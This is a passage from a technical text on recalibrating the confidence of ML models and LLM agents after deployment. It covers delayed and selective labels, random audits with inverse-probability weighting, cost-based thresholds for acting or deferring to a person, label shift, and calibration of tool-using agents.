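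A shorter window can't remove this kind of lag. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and each outcome arrives 1,000 predictions late. Confidence stays 20 points too high for 1,000 predictions before the window starts to fill with outcomes from after the drop. With a window of 200, the delay causes ten times as much total overconfidence as the window does.

Delay can also bias the data, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. A hospital learns of a death at once but can confirm one-year survival only after a year. If the hospital used each outcome as soon as it arrived, the only recent patients in the data would be those who had died, and the estimated risk would be far too high. Schnellinger and colleagues avoided this by grouping patients by transplant date and following each group for a full year.

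While waiting for final outcomes, an engineer can use outcomes that arrive sooner, such as survival after 30 days, or look for changes in the unlabelled inputs. Both approaches require assumptions about how these early signals relate to the final outcome.

### Outcomes seen for only some cases

Sometimes the outcome never arrives. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. An AI system that passes uncertain cases to a person may learn the right answer only for those cases, so its most confident decisions go unchecked. If its accuracy on those decisions falls, calibeating leaves its confidence in them unchanged because it receives no new outcomes at high scores. Online Platt scaling will still adjust that confidence, but by extrapolating from cases with lower scores.

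The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases the system handles alone. Suppose it receives 10,000 cases, passes 2,000 to a person and handles the other 8,000 itself. The engineer checks a random 5% of those 8,000. A case passed to a person counts as "right" if the system's own answer would have been right.

| Cases | Number | Checked | Right among checked | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted right |
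|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Handled alone | 8,000 | 400 | 320 | 20 | 8,000 | 6,400 |

The audits show that the system is right on about 80% of the cases it handles alone, with a standard error of 2 points. Without the audits, an engineer would know only its 60% accuracy on the harder cases. Pooling all 2,400 checked cases gives 63%, which is too low for the whole population because harder cases are overrepresented in the sample.

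Inverse-probability weighting corrects the proportions by dividing each checked case by its probability of being checked, $\pi_i$. The weighted accuracy is 7,600/10,000, or 76%. The same weights can go into a temperature or Platt fit:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{\ell_i(\beta)}{\pi_i}.$$

Each checked case is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being checked. A case with a 5% chance contributes 20 times its loss in 5% of samples and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution equals its loss. Unlike the importance weights for covariate shift, these weights need no estimation, because the engineer sets the probabilities. The system must randomly choose which cases to check and record each case's probability at the time. Every case also needs some chance of being checked, for the same reason that importance weighting needs overlap.

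Audits can use unequal rates, such as a higher rate for cases likely to contain errors. Ma and colleagues note that a sample enriched with rare events would need this weighting to recover calibration for the population. But very low rates reduce the effective sample size, which is only about 620 for the 2,400 checked cases in the example. They also delay the response to change. A window of 200 audits covers 4,000 of the cases the system handled alone, so a sudden fall in accuracy would take a long time to show up fully in the confidence.

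Random audits don't solve the problem of predictions changing the outcomes they predict. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using a clinical model can alter the relation between its inputs and patients' outcomes. If doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk and more of them survive as a result, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Lowering its predictions to match could then lead doctors to withhold that treatment from similar patients.

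## What recalibration changes in decisions to act or ask

Many systems act on their own when their confidence score is above a threshold and ask a person when it is below. The score has to rank cases well, so that the system asks about the ones it is most likely to get wrong. It also has to be accurate enough to use in setting the threshold. Temperature and Platt scaling mostly help with setting the threshold.

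### Why the ranking stays the same

A correction $g$ is strictly increasing if a higher score always gets a higher corrected score. For any two cases with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$s_1>s_2\iff g(s_1)>g(s_2).$$

In the binary case, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function of the original score, and so is Platt scaling with a positive slope. Neither changes the order of the cases, so a system that asks about the 20% of cases with the lowest scores will ask about the same cases before and after recalibration.

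AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that preserves this order doesn't change it, as Afrin and Shihab prove. In their audit of language-model judges, the average AUROC was 0.611 with and without temperature scaling. It fell to 0.588 with Platt scaling fitted on source data, because some slopes were almost zero, and to 0.589 with isotonic regression, which gives many different scores the same value.

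The same rule applies when a judge picks the best of several answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction leads to the same choice as the raw scores, except when there are ties. Ties were common in the paper's data, at 67%, but breaking them at random does not systematically improve the choice.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that outline regions in images. Temperature scaling left the AUROC for detecting errors at 0.722 and did not reduce errors after deferral, while ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043.

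With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 3, 2 and −10, and another has 3, 1 and 1. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at $T=1$, but 0.62 and 0.58 at $T=2$. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), such reordering has brought small improvements in practice, but better selection generally requires more than a monotone correction of the score.

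Using information besides the score can improve the ranking. Suppose the model that answers history and arithmetic questions with confidence 0.8 gets equal numbers of each and must pass half of them to a person. Every question has the same score, so the model can't use it to choose which half to pass on, and 20% of the answers it keeps are wrong. A correction that also uses the subject sets the confidence to 0.95 for history and 0.65 for arithmetic. The model then passes on the arithmetic questions, and only 5% of the answers it keeps are wrong.

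A shift can also damage the ranking. The judges' AUROC changed by an average of 0.117 between source and target domains. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether satellite-image classifiers became more accurate when they abstained on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The accuracy gain shrank to zero as the simulated corruption became more severe, and turned negative for the most overconfident encoders because their errors had become too confident to fall within that 10%.

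### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong action costs $C_e$, asking costs $C_a$, and the person asked always knows the right answer. If the system has a probability $p$ of being right, acting costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p>1-\frac{C_a}{C_e}.$$

If a wrong refund costs \$50 and asking a colleague costs \$5, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 0.90. If the error costs \$500, the threshold is 0.99. If the colleague is wrong in a fraction $r$ of cases, the threshold falls by $r$, so with $r=0.04$ the threshold for the \$50 refund is 0.86.

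These thresholds are correct only if the probabilities are accurate. The earlier model, for example, gives every prediction a logit of 4 and is right 70% of the time on the target. If an error costs \$25 and asking costs \$5, the threshold is 0.80. With the old temperature, the model's confidence is 0.90, so it always acts, at an average cost of \$7.50. Fitting the temperature on the target lowers its confidence to 0.70, so it always asks, at a cost of \$5.

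The engineer could have got the same result by moving the threshold. A threshold of 0.80 with the new temperature of 4.72 selects the same cases as a threshold of 0.9986 on the raw probabilities. If every case has the same costs, the engineer can use a few target labels to choose the threshold directly. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when costs vary, because each case then needs its own threshold.

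The labels used for recalibration should come from the cases that reach the decision. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) studied a system that selects advertisements in stages before an auction. ECE rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although the model had not changed. A correction applied just before the auction reduced ECE by 60–71%. Selecting cases by score alone would not break calibration, but a filter that uses other information can change how often cases with the same score turn out positive.

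### A better Brier score with worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab tested how recalibration affects a judge's decision to accept an answer. A judge accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty of 0.5. They applied Platt scaling to each of the 64 combinations of judge and domain, fitting it on the other domains.

The correction raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed many scores below the 0.5 threshold, so coverage, the share of answers accepted, fell from 0.74 to 0.37. The extra abstentions account for 0.185 of the 0.221 increase in expected cost. Temperature scaling would have left every decision unchanged, because it can't move a score across 0.5.

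The size of the increase is hard to interpret. If abstaining costs 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 is right when accepting a wrong answer costs 1. At a coverage of 0.37, the total cost would then be at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685. The reported cost is higher, so if errors and abstentions were the only costs, an error must have cost more than 1, and the best threshold was above 0.5.

In the main audit, Platt scaling fitted on one source domain at a time lowered the average Brier score by 0.052. Decisions can still get worse when the Brier score improves, because the score averages over all thresholds and a deployed system uses only one.

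To see this, set the cost of an error to 1, so that a threshold of $\tau$ corresponds to an asking cost of $1-\tau$. Compare the system with one that knows which of its answers are right. Acting on a wrong answer costs 1 when asking would have cost $1-\tau$, an excess of $\tau$. Asking about a right answer wastes $1-\tau$. For a score $p$, the excess cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

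$$\int_p^1(1-\tau)\,d\tau=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\ \text{if right},\qquad \int_0^p\tau\,d\tau=\frac{p^2}{2}\ \text{if wrong}.$$

In both cases the average cost is half the Brier score. A correction can therefore reduce the average cost while increasing the cost at the threshold in use. Suppose a judge gives a group of answers a score of 0.95, 60% of them are right, and a correction fitted on other data lowers the score to 0.45.

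| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.363 | Accept | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.263 | Abstain | 0.50 |

The corrected score is much closer to 0.60, but it is on the wrong side of the threshold. A correction that calibrated the score on the target would avoid this problem, because the cost-based threshold would then give the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the score.

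### Fixed thresholds when class frequencies change

Iqbal and colleagues measured how a fixed confidence threshold performs under simulated label shift. For each model, they set the threshold to accept the most confident 80% of answers on unshifted data, then measured the error rate among accepted answers as class frequencies changed. The table shows the increase in this error rate on financial news, in percentage points, over 200 moderate shifts.

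| Model | Average | 95th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.4 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Nimble-9B, an open typed decision model | 2.3 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model | 2.1 | 27.3 | 34.7 |
| Classifier trained on the task | 0.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

The averages are small because some shifts make difficult classes more common and others make them rarer. A deployed system faces only one shift, which could be among the worst. Suppose a model accepts the same fraction of cases from each of two classes, and is wrong on 5% of accepted answers in one class and 40% in the other. If the harder class grows from 20% to 80% of cases, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 12% to 33%.

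In a planned comparison over 50 fixed shifts, Jev's error rate on financial news rose by 2.5 points more than the trained classifier's. Over 2,000 shifts, the difference averaged 0.5 points. Without any shift, the gap in error rates was much larger, at 20.5% against 7.9%.

These results are for uncorrected probabilities, so they measure the damage from shift, not how well recalibration repairs it. They also use a threshold set by coverage, whereas a threshold set by cost depends on the confidence values and can fail even without a shift. On hate speech, Jev gave 45.5% of the original test examples a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. Iqbal and colleagues recommend rechecking thresholds on target data.

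A shift can also bring in cases where none of the available options is right. In another test, an automatic step chose which group of user intents to offer each model and sometimes left out the correct intent. The language models and typed decision models were still 70–84% confident on these cases, compared with 42–51% for the trained classifier.

### How tools change an agent's confidence

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as web search. Giving a model a tool can change both its accuracy and its confidence, so a correction fitted beforehand may no longer be right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model: one with no tool, one that could use a tool when prompted, and one trained to use it. The table shows the average stated confidence on questions that all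 three got wrong.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this happened because a search nearly always returns something, even when the results don't answer the question, while an interpreter reports errors when code fails. But the experiment does not separate the tool's effect from the task's, because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical. Even with the interpreter, confidence in wrong answers remained very high.

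These comparisons only measure overconfidence. To reduce it, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. They trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and also tested on SimpleQA-verified, a separate set of factual questions. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
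|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search training | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.702 |
| The same, with a temperature of 1.5 | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Reward with a full Brier penalty | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Reward that separates right and wrong answers | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.763 |

The full Brier penalty gave the best calibration but made the agent much less accurate. Under this penalty, right and wrong answers earn the same reward when confidence is zero, so the agent gains little by attempting a hard question. The last method gives every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

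Training also improved the ranking, which temperature scaling could not do. The ECE comparison is less fair, because the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an ECE of 0.152, lower than the last method's. But its Brier score would have been 0.25, so the trained agent's confidence was still more useful.

### A calibrator trained on several kinds of task

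*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) recalibrates an agent's confidence without changing the agent. The method uses the token probabilities from every step of a run to compute 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps and how stable it is in the final step. A logistic regression then predicts from these features whether the run succeeded. Because the regression uses many features, it can change the ranking of runs as well as their probabilities of success.

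A calibrator trained on one dataset sometimes worked well on another. One trained on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.070 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on a dataset of graduate-level science questions, the SimpleQA calibrator had an ECE of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one trained on that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a general agent calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. For each multi-feature calibrator, the table shows the version with the lower ECE, except for the two single-domain calibrators, which used all 48 features.

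| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Calibrator trained on factual questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Calibrator trained on reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| General agent calibrator | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Calibrator trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The general calibrator had the lowest ECE without using any GAIA labels, but training on GAIA gave a better Brier score and ranking. By Brier score, the general calibrator closed about two-thirds of the gap between the better single-domain calibrator and the one trained on GAIA. The general calibrator's score of 0.245 was still barely better than the 0.25 from always giving a confidence of 0.5, so it would be of limited help in deciding which runs to trust.

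### Outcome predictors moved to a new agent

A separate model can also predict during a run whether an agent will succeed, which saves money if the system can stop the run early. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether such predictors stay calibrated on an agent they were not trained on. It measures how much calibration worsens under this shift but does not propose a correction.

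The data covered 10 agents on 500 software tasks. For each agent, Cao trained a predictor on the other nine and stopped a run when the predicted probability of success or of failure reached 0.95. On average, predictions of success were overconfident by 1.9 percentage points and predictions of failure by 10.6.

The error on predicted successes was much larger for one agent than on average. When the predictor stopped runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini because success seemed nearly certain, only 78.3% of those runs had actually succeeded. If the threshold of 0.95 reflects how bad each outcome is, a wrong stop is 20 times as bad as letting a run finish. Each of these stops would then be, on average, 4.3 times as bad as letting the run finish.

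Cao also used the odds correction for label shift to adjust the predictions for each agent's true success rate. This reduced the average error in failure predictions from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but the error in success predictions for GPT-5 mini fell only from 18.6 to 14.2, so the correction was not enough even with the true success rates.

Cao applied one predictor to two unseen agents at a time to check whether differences in training explained the result. In most pairs, the two agents had similar errors. Two large errors persisted across the tests, with medians of 13.8 points when the predictor expected GPT-5 mini to succeed and 11.1 points when it expected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to fail. Neither error was confirmed on a second benchmark, where the predictor never stopped a GPT-5 mini run for predicted success.

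Stopping a run prevents the engineer from learning whether it would have succeeded, so an engineer who adds a new agent needs to let some flagged runs finish. With 50 such runs chosen at random, the standard error of the measured success rate would be about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect an error as large as the one for GPT-5 mini.
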